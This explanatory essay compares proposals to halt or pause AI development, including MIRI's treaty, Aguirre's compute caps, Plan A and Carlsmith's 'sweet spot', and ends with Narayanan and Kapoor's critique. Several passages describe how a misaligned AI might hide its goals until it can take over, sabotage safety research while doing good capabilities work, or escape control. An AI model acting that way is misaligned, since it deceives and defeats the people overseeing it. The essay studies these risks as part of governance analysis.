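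If the three premises were the whole argument, each would need a probability of about 97%, given the ones before it, to produce MIRI's 90% figure. At 80% each, the result would be 51%, and at 46% each, it would still be about 10%.

MIRI's policy staff think a 10% chance of catastrophe is enough to justify a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) points out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Someone can therefore doubt that catastrophe is as likely as MIRI believes and still support a halt, provided they expect it to lower the risk.

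### Why MIRI doubts that weaker AI can solve the problem

Several AI companies hope to use AI for alignment research, the work of giving AI the goals its developers intend. That plan requires AI that is strong enough to help greatly but too weak to disempower humanity. Rogero (2025), in *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment*, doubts that such a range of ability exists. He argues that an AI better at safety research than groups of human experts would also be able to work out its own goals, notice that they differ from its developers' and wonder why it should help. It might also be capable enough to take over.

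Yudkowsky and Soares add that people could not tell a correct solution from a wrong one. Researchers already struggle to agree on which plans are good, even with years to think and nobody trying to fool them. If developers reject every proposal in which they find a flaw, the AI will eventually produce one whose flaw is too complicated for them to find. If they catch the AI deceiving them, they will know not to trust it, but they still won't know how to build one they can trust.

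Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research disagreed with Rogero in the comments on his post. Greenblatt thinks it may be much easier to align an AI that is only just able to take over safety research than to align a superintelligence directly. Such an AI would have to avoid plotting against people and try hard even on work they can't easily check, but it would not have to share all human values. Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris thinks developers might get useful work even from an AI that knows its goals differ from theirs, a possibility Rogero had mostly left for later.

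Rogero's main answer to Greenblatt is that if we could build a powerful AI with the right goals, we would not need it to solve alignment. This argument works only if aligning the first research-capable AI is about as hard as aligning superintelligence. Greenblatt denies this, but Rogero thinks aligning even a weak AI thoroughly would take such deep understanding that the same methods would mostly work for superintelligence too.

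Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer that people with enhanced intelligence do the research. Such people would still have human motives, which should make them easier to trust than an AI of similar ability. But if enhancement had to begin before birth, the researchers would take about twenty years to grow up, so this plan would work only with a very long halt. Rogero might allow specialised AI to help with enhancement if a treaty could permit it without large loopholes.

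### The halt MIRI proposes

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead an international agreement to stop AI from getting more capable while leaving current models in use. The agreement would limit the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

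The agreement's upper limit on training compute is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Under the agreement, people could keep using it, but nobody could train a new model on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

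Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored facilities. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At roughly 10^15 operations a second per chip, a hidden cluster of that size would have to run continuously for about two years to reach the training limit of 10^24 operations. Governments would track new chips through the few companies that make them. Finding existing chips would be harder and would require intelligence work, power-use data, inspections and whistleblowers.

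The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research, which is few enough that governments could interview many of them and watch for secret projects. Countries could punish violations with sanctions and, if those failed, take stronger action to disrupt the offending project.

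The halt would end when AI no longer posed a catastrophic danger. Possible conditions include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, expert agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last decades because nobody knows how long the research will take.

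In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's Technical Governance Team proposes an "off switch", meaning the monitoring systems and legal powers needed to halt AI development. Governments could build it before they agree that a halt is necessary. The team compares this plan with a US government race to superintelligence, light regulation like today's, and a world in which countries sabotage each other's AI projects. It rates only its own plan as low-risk for loss of control, but gives that plan a medium risk of bad lock-in, such as a lasting global dictatorship, and admits that a halt is not a complete strategy.

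### Aguirre's line at full AGI

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI as AI that combines high levels of autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing cognitive tasks well). Full AGI has all three at or above the level of top human experts. This is close to TED-AI, the AI Futures Project's threshold for expert-level AI.

Aguirre would allow AI that lacks at least one of three properties (high autonomy, generality and intelligence) because people have a better chance of controlling it. A self-driving car acts independently but only drives. A capable general adviser that acts only when asked leaves the decisions to people, and a personal assistant of modest ability can do only limited damage. A system with all three properties could replace people altogether and pursue its goals without them. He calls the permitted systems "Tool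 AI" and thinks they could still provide most of what people want from AI, including faster medical research.

The boundary would be hard to enforce. Aguirre concedes that pushing one property very far tends to increase the others, and that developers may be able to turn a very capable general adviser into an autonomous agent quite easily. He suggests training advisers to be bad at planning or to avoid questions about what to do, but either would make them less useful, and customers would probably want the restrictions removed.

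Aguirre thinks people might manage AI that merely competes with human experts, but he doubts development would stop there. Companies would compete to improve their AI, which could help design its successors. To explain why nobody could then control it, he imagines a chief executive whose employees all work a hundred times faster than she does. With a superintelligence, he argues, the gap would be more like that between a fern and General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wanted, the fern could not enforce them.

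The comparison makes a good case that people could not supervise a superintelligence's decisions. Aguirre objects that people's survival would then depend on how the AI happened to treat them. He does not claim to know that it would work against them, and the comparison does not show that it would. He also gives reasons to avoid AGI even if alignment were solved. A few companies or governments could use AGI to take most of the world's power, and countries might go to war to stop a rival from getting it first.

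His main limits are on computing power. No AI output could depend on more than 10^27 FLOP in total, including training, and no AI system could run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s. The first cap limits how capable an AI can become, and the second prevents it from thinking much faster than people can follow. Companies would have to report their computing use once it reached 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second.

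Security features in the chips would help enforce the caps. A chip's quick reply to a coded signal would show roughly where it was, since no reply can travel faster than light. Chips could be designed to connect only to others in an approved group, which would limit the size of a cluster. They could also require a new licence after a set amount of computation, so regulators could shut a model down by withholding the next one. Only a handful of companies make advanced AI chips or the machines that produce them, so governments would have few firms to supervise.

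The caps are meant to prevent superintelligence. Aguirre admits that they would have to be much lower to rule out AGI, and he relies mainly on liability to prevent it. Developers of AI with all three properties would be liable for any harm it caused, even if they had not been careless, and in some cases executives could face criminal charges. Developers could avoid this stricter liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

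Liability may discourage companies from building AGI, but it is poorly suited to preventing extinction because no one would survive to sue. A company that thought extinction unlikely might also accept the legal risk in return for enormous profits. Aguirre sees liability as a quick first step and wants regulators to license powerful AI later and judges to be able to order a halt in the meantime.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

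On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence, a much shorter demand with far wider support. Its full text appears in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. One signatory wrote in Asia Times that the signatories were asking for a ban rather than a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023.

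Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, Meghan and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the early signatories of a call to ban superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts more than 50,000 signatures, five of them from Nobel laureates. A forum discussion under plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a poll in which 64% opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The poll shows that people are uneasy about AI, but it doesn't measure how much they would give up for a ban.

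The Statement attracted a wide range of signatories partly because it is short. It does not explain how governments would enforce the ban or how anyone would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. It also does not mention AGI, so someone could sign it and still want companies to build AI that matches top human experts.

| Proposal | What it would stop | Main limits | Conditions for lifting them |
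|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Progress towards AI that can automate AI research | 10^24 FLOP for each training run, and a ban on some AI research | A record of solved alignment problems, expert agreement and controls on misuse |
| Aguirre | Full AGI and superintelligence | 10^27 FLOP in total, 10^20 FLOP per second, and strict liability | Deep scientific understanding and a worldwide public discussion |
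| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence | None given | Scientific consensus and public support |

### Testing methods as AI gets stronger

Many critics of MIRI reject the idea that alignment will come down to a single decisive attempt. AI has become more capable gradually, and companies deploy each new model. If alignment methods are failing, the critics expect increasingly serious accidents, from leaks of private data to major disasters, long before extinction. Researchers could study each failure and fix their methods before building the next model.

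MIRI accepts that researchers can learn from weaker AI, but there will still be a first AI that could take over if it tried. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* replies that the situations before and after that point may be alike in the ways that matter. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even if nobody has tested it there. So MIRI has to show that the new situation is likely to make alignment methods fail, not just that it will be new.

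The best reason to stop before AGI or superintelligence is that an AI with the wrong goals might hide them until it could take over. Suppose AI can reliably hide its goals at one level of ability but can take over only at a much higher level. Researchers could catch and study only the AIs below the first level, and they would have to trust that their methods kept working up to the second. Accidents might even become rarer as AI got better at hiding its goals, which researchers could mistake for progress.

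Gradual progress still helps, because the first AIs that try to hide their goals will probably do it badly, and researchers could learn a lot from them given enough time before stronger models arrive. This makes MIRI's 90% figure hard to justify from the single-attempt argument alone. However, a company that releases much stronger models every few months might not have time to learn from the earlier ones.

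Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that if good behaviour in a weak AI is no evidence of safety, it is hard to see what evidence could change MIRI's mind before it is too late. The conditions that Scher and colleagues set for ending a halt are a partial answer. They would accept a long record of solved alignment problems, but they don't specify which problems would count, so people could argue about that indefinitely.

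### Evasion and collapse

A halt would also have to work even if some developers cheated. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both stopped but didn't enforce the rules elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years. Their plan relies on the two governments to bring other countries in by offering access to AI and threatening sanctions, and they concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to this.

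Large data centres are hard to hide, which makes covert cheating difficult. The plan is more vulnerable to open defiance. It leaves existing AI chips in place, so a country that walked out could start training a powerful model almost at once, leaving others little time to stop it. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could force that country to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but Scher and colleagues rejected this because people would lose the benefits of current AI. They are optimistic that verification and a firm threat of enforcement would be enough. That may be true while every major power fears superintelligence, but it is harder to believe if one of them no longer does.

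A halt that collapsed after five years might still be worthwhile, because researchers would have had five more years to work on alignment. But the world could end up worse off if a less careful government then took the lead, or if governments abused their new powers to monitor computing by turning them on their own citizens. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk of authoritarian abuse but think superintelligence would create a greater one, because a handful of people might control it.

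### Algorithmic progress

Limits on computing power become less effective as developers learn to do more with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer would need only 10^22 FLOP for what takes 10^24 today. The 16 unmonitored H100s could then finish the job in about a week instead of two years, and eventually ordinary home computers would be enough.

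Some advances also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Governments might get no warning before another breakthrough of that size, and an entirely different way of building AI might need very little computing power.

This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as training. The research ban is the most intrusive part of its plan, because governments would have to police research as well as hardware, but without it the other limits would last only a few years. Aguirre does not propose a comparable ban. He cites a study in which the computation needed for image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that pace, an AI within his cap five years from now could be as capable as one using about a hundred times as much computation today. His limits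 would therefore work only for a time, and he accepts that governments might have to keep lowering the caps or replace them with rules based on what an AI can do.

Existing AI is another problem for both plans. Scher and colleagues thought their agreement would be enough if governments adopted it soon, but warned that AI able to automate much of AI research could find ways around the limits on computing power. METR's November 2026 report suggests that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic considerably. If a halt restricted only training, companies could keep using such models, so governments would probably also have to monitor how people use existing AI. Scher and colleagues wanted to act early partly to avoid these more invasive controls.

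## The case for holding at expert-level AI and using it for safety work

Halting before AGI would deprive safety research of the help that more capable AI could give. In a March 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that people would be extremely foolish to give up on that help now. He expects AI to do more and more of the work of advancing AI capabilities, and he fears that safety research will fall far behind unless AI speeds it up too. He suggests that the best time to slow down may be when AI can do a great deal of safety work but is still too weak to take over.

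### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith thinks people need three abilities, which he calls security factors, to get safely from today's AI to superintelligence. Safety progress is the ability to build more capable AI safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to measure and forecast the danger of each step. Capability restraint is the ability to slow down or stop when the next step would be too dangerous.

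AI could do alignment research, from proposing ideas to running the experiments, and it could make the world's computers harder for a rogue AI to break into. It could design tests for dangerous abilities and make forecasts that people could later score for accuracy. It could also help governments find a deal that suits them all and check that the others keep to it.

Whether this is enough depends on two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, companies use AI to build more capable AI, which helps them build the next generation. In the safety loop, people use AI they can already handle safely to strengthen the security factors, which lets them handle more capable AI. The safety loop has to outpace the capabilities loop or hold it back.

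Suppose AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast but leaves safety research at human speed. In one year, there would be ten years' worth of capabilities progress but only one year's worth of safety research. If AI sped up both tenfold, safety researchers would also get ten years' worth of work done in that year. A long global pause could also close the gap, but Carlsmith doubts that governments will manage one, so he doesn't want to rely on restraint alone.

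### Why a pause may buy most in the usable range

Carlsmith calls the usable range of capability the "sweet spot". AI in this range is capable enough to radically improve the security factors, provided people can get it to do the work, but has no realistic way to disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken.

The lower limit depends on the task, since AI might become useful for negotiating agreements before it becomes useful for alignment research. The upper limit rises as people improve their defences, which AI could help them do.

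If developers pause within this range, they can use the extra time to have AI do safety research, without people's survival depending on its goodwill. If they pause earlier, the research in that time is done mostly by humans. If they pause later, people have to trust AI not to take over.

Human-level AIs could do far more alignment research during a pause than people could. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo imagines a billion human-level AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed. A thousand people working on alignment for ten years would do 10,000 years of research, which the AIs would match in about three seconds. This comparison ignores the time experiments take and counts bad research the same as good, but a pause with such researchers could still be worth far more than one without them.

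Carlsmith is not at all sure that people will get this chance. AI might become able to disempower humanity before it can help much, which is close to Rogero's reason for thinking that AI cannot solve alignment for us. Even if the range exists, AI might improve so quickly that developers pass through it before they can use it. Holding there would also be frightening, because AI in this range would be nearly powerful enough to take over and could rapidly build more capable successors if someone set it to work on them.

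Carlsmith also questions whether people should save their restraint for this range. Governments and companies may tolerate only so much delay, and an early pause would then use up time that would be worth more later. But an early pause could also make later ones easier, because governments would get practice at cooperating, build the means to enforce limits, and get used to the idea that limits are possible. Carlsmith thinks people are right to distrust anyone who races toward disaster while promising to stop at the last moment. If restraint does grow with practice, the value of pausing at expert level is no reason to put off slowing down until then.

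### Getting honest and useful work from AI

Carlsmith's most basic worry, which Yudkowsky and Soares share, is that developers may not be able to tell good alignment research from bad. If they can't, they can't reliably train AI to do it well, and an AI might produce work that looks convincing but is wrong, without any intention to deceive.

Sabotage would be worse. An AI that wanted power would have a reason to do poor safety research, because good safety research might stop it. It could still do excellent capabilities work, where developers can more easily see whether a model has improved, so its overall record would look good. If the usable range does not exist, people would have to solve much of the alignment problem before they could safely ask AI to help with it.

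Even if AI could do the work honestly, it might learn to do it too late. In Redwood Research's trials in early 2026, AI did months' worth of easily checked programming but was poor at choosing research ideas. That gives some reason to expect a delay, because much of alignment research needs this kind of judgement. By the time AI has it, the capabilities loop may leave only weeks or months to use it, and companies might prefer to use their AI on products. METR has found that AI is already speeding up progress at Anthropic, which makes the lack of time more worrying than when Carlsmith wrote.

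A pause directly solves only the lack of time. People could use that time to study the AI they have and improve how they check its work, but if they cannot tell whether they are making progress, they will not know when it is safe to end the pause.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay added that it is not enough for one careful company to hold its AI in the usable range, because a rival could push past that range and the rival's AI could still take over. Carlsmith had acknowledged this problem in an earlier essay, and it is why the most detailed plan for holding at expert level begins with a treaty.

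### The agreement in *AI 2040: Plan A*

That plan is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo published in July 2026. Like *AI 2027*, it is a year-by-year story, but it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without government action, but the United States and China delay it to 2040.

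Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal that gives the US and China time to make AI safe without either fearing that the other will cut corners and race ahead. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the writers assume the US government makes good decisions but have other countries follow their own interests, even when this means cheating. In the plan, China agrees to the deal because it is losing the race and shares American fears about where AI is heading.

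Both countries begin by declaring where their AI chips are and stopping new training runs. They then move the chips to data centres that the other country can inspect, and send newly made chips there too. The group estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips.

| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Late 2020s | The US and China agree to regulate AI jointly and temporarily stop new training runs |
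| 2030 | They have the infrastructure to carry out the rest of the plan |
| Early 2030s | Companies train more capable AI, under a limit that both countries raise at the same rate |
| Mid-2030s | Both countries pause at about the level of top human experts |
| 2036–2037 | Only 8% of Americans still have jobs |
| About 2040 | People hand some government powers to AI they have come to trust, and superintelligence follows |

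Companies have to publish how they train their AI, but customers' conversations stay private. Publication lets outside researchers find dangerous practices and lets slower companies catch up, so no company or country gets far ahead of the others. The economy grows extremely fast throughout, by about 85% a year in 2032 and 2033. Governments later cap growth at one doubling a year. A citizens' dividend replaces the wages people lose to AI.

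### From restricted AI to superintelligence

The plan for alignment starts with AI that people do not fully trust, so they use technical restrictions and monitor it closely as it works. They use what they learn to build expert-level AI that is honest and cooperative, even if nobody can guarantee that it would behave well in every situation. Huge numbers of these AIs then do alignment research. The hope is that they will find a way to build AI that people can properly understand, or even prove safe.

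In the handover that Alexander describes at the end of this process, people keep making policy, but AI gets the final say over a few powers that someone could use to destroy the world or seize control of it. A president could still set the budget, for example, but an AI in charge of nuclear weapons would refuse to launch them as part of a coup. Building superintelligence requires a higher standard of safety than this handover does. In the scenario, the AIs reach that standard soon after 2040, but Alexander would let them wait until 2100 if they needed to. Kokotajlo likewise says the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

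A supplement to the plan, summarised in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, gives a more exact reason for stopping near expert level. It covers a less cooperative world where a responsible company leads its rivals by one to twelve months. The company's best default is to pause once its AI is generally capable enough to take over AI research and safety work, even if nobody can trust it with that work yet. Less capable AI would do less of the safety work. More capable AI might not do much more, because people would have to hold it back while they made sure they understood its results.

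The roadmap acknowledges that AI takeover may still be the most likely outcome for that company, because a lead of a few months leaves too little time for safety work. Plan A relies on much the same kind of work but gives people years to do it.

The AI may be hard to trust for much of that time. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* notes that AI lie detectors become reliable only in 2037, so during the first years of the pause, people would have to rely on the AI's research without a dependable way to tell whether the AI was being honest. This is Carlsmith's problem of checking the work, and the extra years help only if people make progress on it.

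### Reasons to prefer this to a complete halt

The AI Futures Project also outlines a complete halt, which it calls Plan S. *A short summary of AI 2040* objects mainly that a halt would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and that the longer it lasted, the more likely someone would be to secretly build superintelligence. Alexander points to the New START nuclear treaty, which broke down over Ukraine, and to the nuclear deal with Iran, which he says barely lasted two years.

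Plan A could collapse for the same reasons. If it did so after ten years, people might have billions of researcher-years of work by expert-level AI, compared with ten years of mostly human alignment research after a complete halt. But the world would also have far more AI chips and much more capable AI. *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes a warning that a race to superintelligence would then be much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had tried the plan. The reviewer isn't convinced and thinks knowledge of alignment may matter more than speed.

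The group proposes making the build-up of chips reversible. Each country could hold switches that disable the other's new data centres. The US could also build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that either country could destroy the other's chips without attacking its home territory. If the agreement failed, both would return to roughly the computing power they started with. They would keep everything companies had published about AI in the meantime, so a new race would probably go faster than the old one.

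Hidden chips also limit how long the pause can last. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, half of them used for AI research, while a secret Chinese project has about 500,000. The open projects therefore start with about 200 times as much computing power for research. A reader asked why the secret project would need more than ten years to finish work that would have taken only a year when the pause began. The AI Futures Project replied that progress depends heavily on computing power, and that the secret project would have very little.

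Both plans would also become riskier the longer they lasted. Better algorithms would gradually make small numbers of hidden chips more dangerous, as they would under MIRI's halt. Alexander adds that a very long delay would leave people without AI's help against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers, so he thinks a delay of decades is justified but one of centuries is not.

These arguments make a good case for using the time under an agreement well, but they don't clearly favour Plan A. If expert-level AI turned out to be of little use in safety research, people would take on its dangers for very little benefit. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would avoid those dangers while it lasted, which could be decades. The AI Futures Project told a reader that Plan S is a serious proposal and might be better than Plan A.

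### Whether millions of expert-level AIs would stay at expert level

Another reader found it hard to believe that people could live alongside millions of human-level AIs for ten years and still have a choice about handing over power. The AIs might build superintelligence because someone told them to, or they might take control themselves. Ten years also looks long compared with the timeline in the group's own *AI 2027*. A commenter under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* recalls that an AI in that story works out how to align its successor to itself in about two months, by thinking much faster than people do.

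The AI Futures Project replied that its plan rests on two claims. The first is that people can keep AI under control up to about the level of top experts if progress is slow and research is open. The second is that AI will then solve alignment adequately within a couple of years. If the first claim is wrong, people should pause at a lower level, and if the second is wrong, they should pause for longer.

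This is a sensible answer if people find out in time, but they may not, because a secretly uncooperative AI would try to make both claims look true.

The number of AIs is also a problem, because limiting each AI's capability does not limit what they can do together. Kokotajlo expects the population of expert-level AIs to double once or twice a year, so it would grow between 32-fold and about 1,000-fold over a five-year pause. Plan A's cap on economic growth would slow the increase, but even one doubling a year is fast. A million AIs might be too few to overpower humanity, while a billion equally capable ones might be enough. To stay in the usable range, governments would have to limit the number of AIs or keep improving the precautions against them.

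### Slowing chips instead of algorithms

Plan A lets computing power grow while holding back improvements in algorithms, because inspectors can count chips and a government can destroy them if the deal collapses, but nobody can take back a discovery that a secret project could use. Companies that have to publish their research have less reason to pay for it, since their competitors can copy the results. On a podcast, Dean accepted that this weaker incentive would not be enough and that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

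One commenter prefers the reverse, a plan called "Plan A*" in which governments would heavily restrict the supply of chips but let research on algorithms continue. The commenter thinks this could often gain 15 to 30 years.

Another commenter doubts that governments can regulate algorithms well, and illustrates this with a story in which an Indian company publishes a technique that seems only to make its AI more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that the technique also makes the AI more capable, but the American regulator is small and busy with other complaints. By the time the regulator acts, companies in several countries have copied the technique. The commenter thinks such regulation could at most halve the speed of progress, and would rather have governments control chips and the factories that make them.

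The same commenter would go further than MIRI's plan and destroy the factories along with many existing chips. If the agreement then collapsed, rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, which might be long enough to negotiate another one. The AI Futures Project thought this might be at least as good as Plan A. But it worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain a much bigger advantage if nobody else had many. The commenter answered that the hidden chips would mostly wear out in about five years, that spies would probably find the project, and that even a very capable AI would struggle to take over without large numbers of chips and robots.

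Cutting the supply of chips is attractive if an agreement is likely to fail, but fewer expert-level AIs could then run, so they would do less safety work. This matters less if the main limit on that work is how fast people can check it. The roadmap predicts that human understanding will limit progress once AI is more capable than the level at which it proposes to pause. If human understanding is already the main limit at that level, extra chips would add more to the danger than to the research.

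One reader wanted governments to stop researchers from sharing ideas that might make superintelligence possible with very few chips. The AI Futures Project was open to this but worried that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could use it in secret and neither could be sure the other hadn't. The AI Futures Project expects sudden breakthroughs that need so little computing power to be rare.

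### Time for human enhancement

A longer halt would leave time to make people more intelligent, as MIRI's leaders want. One reader asked why Plan S did not include this. The reader fears we may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon, and would rather leave the problem to wiser people than to AI.

In reply, one of the scenario's writers doubted that more intelligence would reliably make people more careful. Many of the people now racing to build superintelligence are already very clever, and enhanced people might build it faster. Raising everyone's intelligence by three standard deviations, which would bring an average person to a level that about one person in 700 reaches today, would take at least 40 years even if everything moved quickly.

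Enhancing a small number of researchers would take less time. Other commenters think genetic methods could produce much more intelligent children within one generation. A researcher who is planning work on enhancing adults said this would be much harder. Either way, the children would grow up too late for a plan that ends in 2040.

AI in the usable range might bring human enhancement sooner. The roadmap guesses, with very low confidence, that capable AI and an enormous budget could make it possible to copy a human brain into software within three to five years. The copies could then run at AI speed and check work that people could not otherwise trust. If that guess is even roughly right, supporters of enhancement would have a reason to prefer a pause at expert level to a complete halt, though they would still have to accept the risk of building expert-level AI first.

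### Kokotajlo's doubts

Kokotajlo thinks people would probably solve alignment if governments carried out Plan A very well. Even then, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%. He and his co-authors see only a 5% to 20% chance that governments will adopt this plan or something like it. He told 80,000 Hours that overall he thinks "we are not going to solve these problems in time".

Kokotajlo has several reasons for thinking a few months would be too short. An AI might hide a failure until it no longer needed to. Developers might have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart a training run with a different design. Each safety measure could also slow training. He thinks even a decade would probably not be enough for human researchers working alone.

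The timetable has also become harder to meet since the interview, in which he described a US president facing the decision about Plan A in 2028 or 2029. If the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecasts are roughly right, an agreement reached in 2029 might come after AI had passed the level at which both countries were supposed to pause.

Many people also see no need for an agreement. The most prominent objection Zvi found among reactions to the plan was that superintelligence is not coming soon, so there is no reason to make large sacrifices to delay it. The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that even a superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful, and found the whole scenario implausible.

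Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects this to slow China too, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American advances. A possible first step is to require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research. That limit would slow AI before it could do most of the safety work, and Carlsmith thinks a delay at that stage may help less. But the limit would give governments some practice at restraint before they needed much more of it.

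## The case that no single threshold decides the outcome

Plans to stop or pause at a particular level of AI assume that the danger depends mainly on whether AI gets past that level. Two groups of researchers reject that assumption, for opposite reasons. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people can stay in control however capable AI becomes. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues think people could permanently lose control even if no AI ever tries to take it.

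### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they think society should treat it like other powerful technologies, such as electricity. They expect AI to change the world perhaps as much as electricity did.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case against thresholds depends on separating capability, which is how well an AI solves the tasks it is given, from power, which is its ability to change the world around it. *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) applies this distinction to Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI". Amodei, who runs Anthropic, imagines an AI that can prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software, which are capabilities. His AI also orders materials, directs experiments and gives people instructions, which it can do only if someone gives it the accounts, equipment and authority. Because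 people decide whether to do so, Narayanan and Kapoor see no level of capability at which control becomes impossible.

It also follows that nobody can tell from a laboratory test how an AI will affect the world. Under OpenAI's definition, AGI has to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. An AI could not do a medical researcher's job, however clever it was, if society refused to let it run large experiments on patients. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect, and that a company's claim to have built it should not change what governments do.

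### Why they expect slow effects

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new capability to its effects on society into four stages. Researchers develop the capability, companies build it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Better AI does little to speed up the last stage. For example, air traffic control still uses technology from the mid-twentieth century, although the cost of this is well known.

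*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives figures on how slowly people change their habits. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures predate the capability gains of 2026, but Narayanan and Kapoor say breakthroughs are no reason to doubt their view, because they never expected capabilities to stop improving.

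If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, knowing when AI will reach a threshold does little to help us predict when it will change people's lives. Kokotajlo's record partly supports their view. They call the technical predictions in his 2021 essay about 2026 eerily accurate but say that its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and Kokotajlo has conceded the second point.

Their argument is weaker for AI research itself. An AI company can give a new model to its own researchers immediately, without waiting for hospitals or regulators to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI already does a significant part of this research, but they expect computing costs, the need to collect real-world data, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas to limit how much faster it can go.

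They admit that their whole thesis could be wrong, and say this would be more likely if AI could keep building better versions of itself, because some of its effects might then be sudden. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed therefore counts against them, though it falls far short of runaway self-improvement. They want early warning of such a change, and plan to turn one of their projects into a system for detecting when AI can transform particular kinds of work. So they use many capability thresholds, but treat none as enough to cause an effect by itself.

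Their view has changed little since AI's gains in 2026. Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), that he still expects the main effects to take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their main essays, *at a glance*, includes one from June 2026 arguing that AI will not replace software engineers and one from August arguing that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

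### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and they say this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Many of the limits on an AI's power are outside the AI, such as the permissions it has, the people who must approve its actions and the laws its owner must obey, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They expect most companies to keep such limits because unsupervised mistakes are expensive, and they want regulators to step in where that is not enough. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology blogger, summarises their view that people would spend more and more of their working time controlling AI as a result.

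They also doubt that AI can far surpass people at everything. They predict that it will not do meaningfully better than trained teams with simple software at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. More computation keeps improving play in chess, but they think a good forecasting team can already extract most of the useful information from the available data, and that the rest is unpredictable.

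Scott Alexander replied that evolution had no reason to make humans nearly perfect forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability comes from our tools, including AI, and so can improve as AI does. But if a team needs advanced AI to keep up with AI, the team's success is poor evidence that people could remain in control of AI.

The prediction about persuasion is narrow, too. An AI could win debates and raise money for charity without getting anyone to act against their own interests. It might not need to do that to take over, since it could pay people for work that seemed harmless and never tell them what the work was for.

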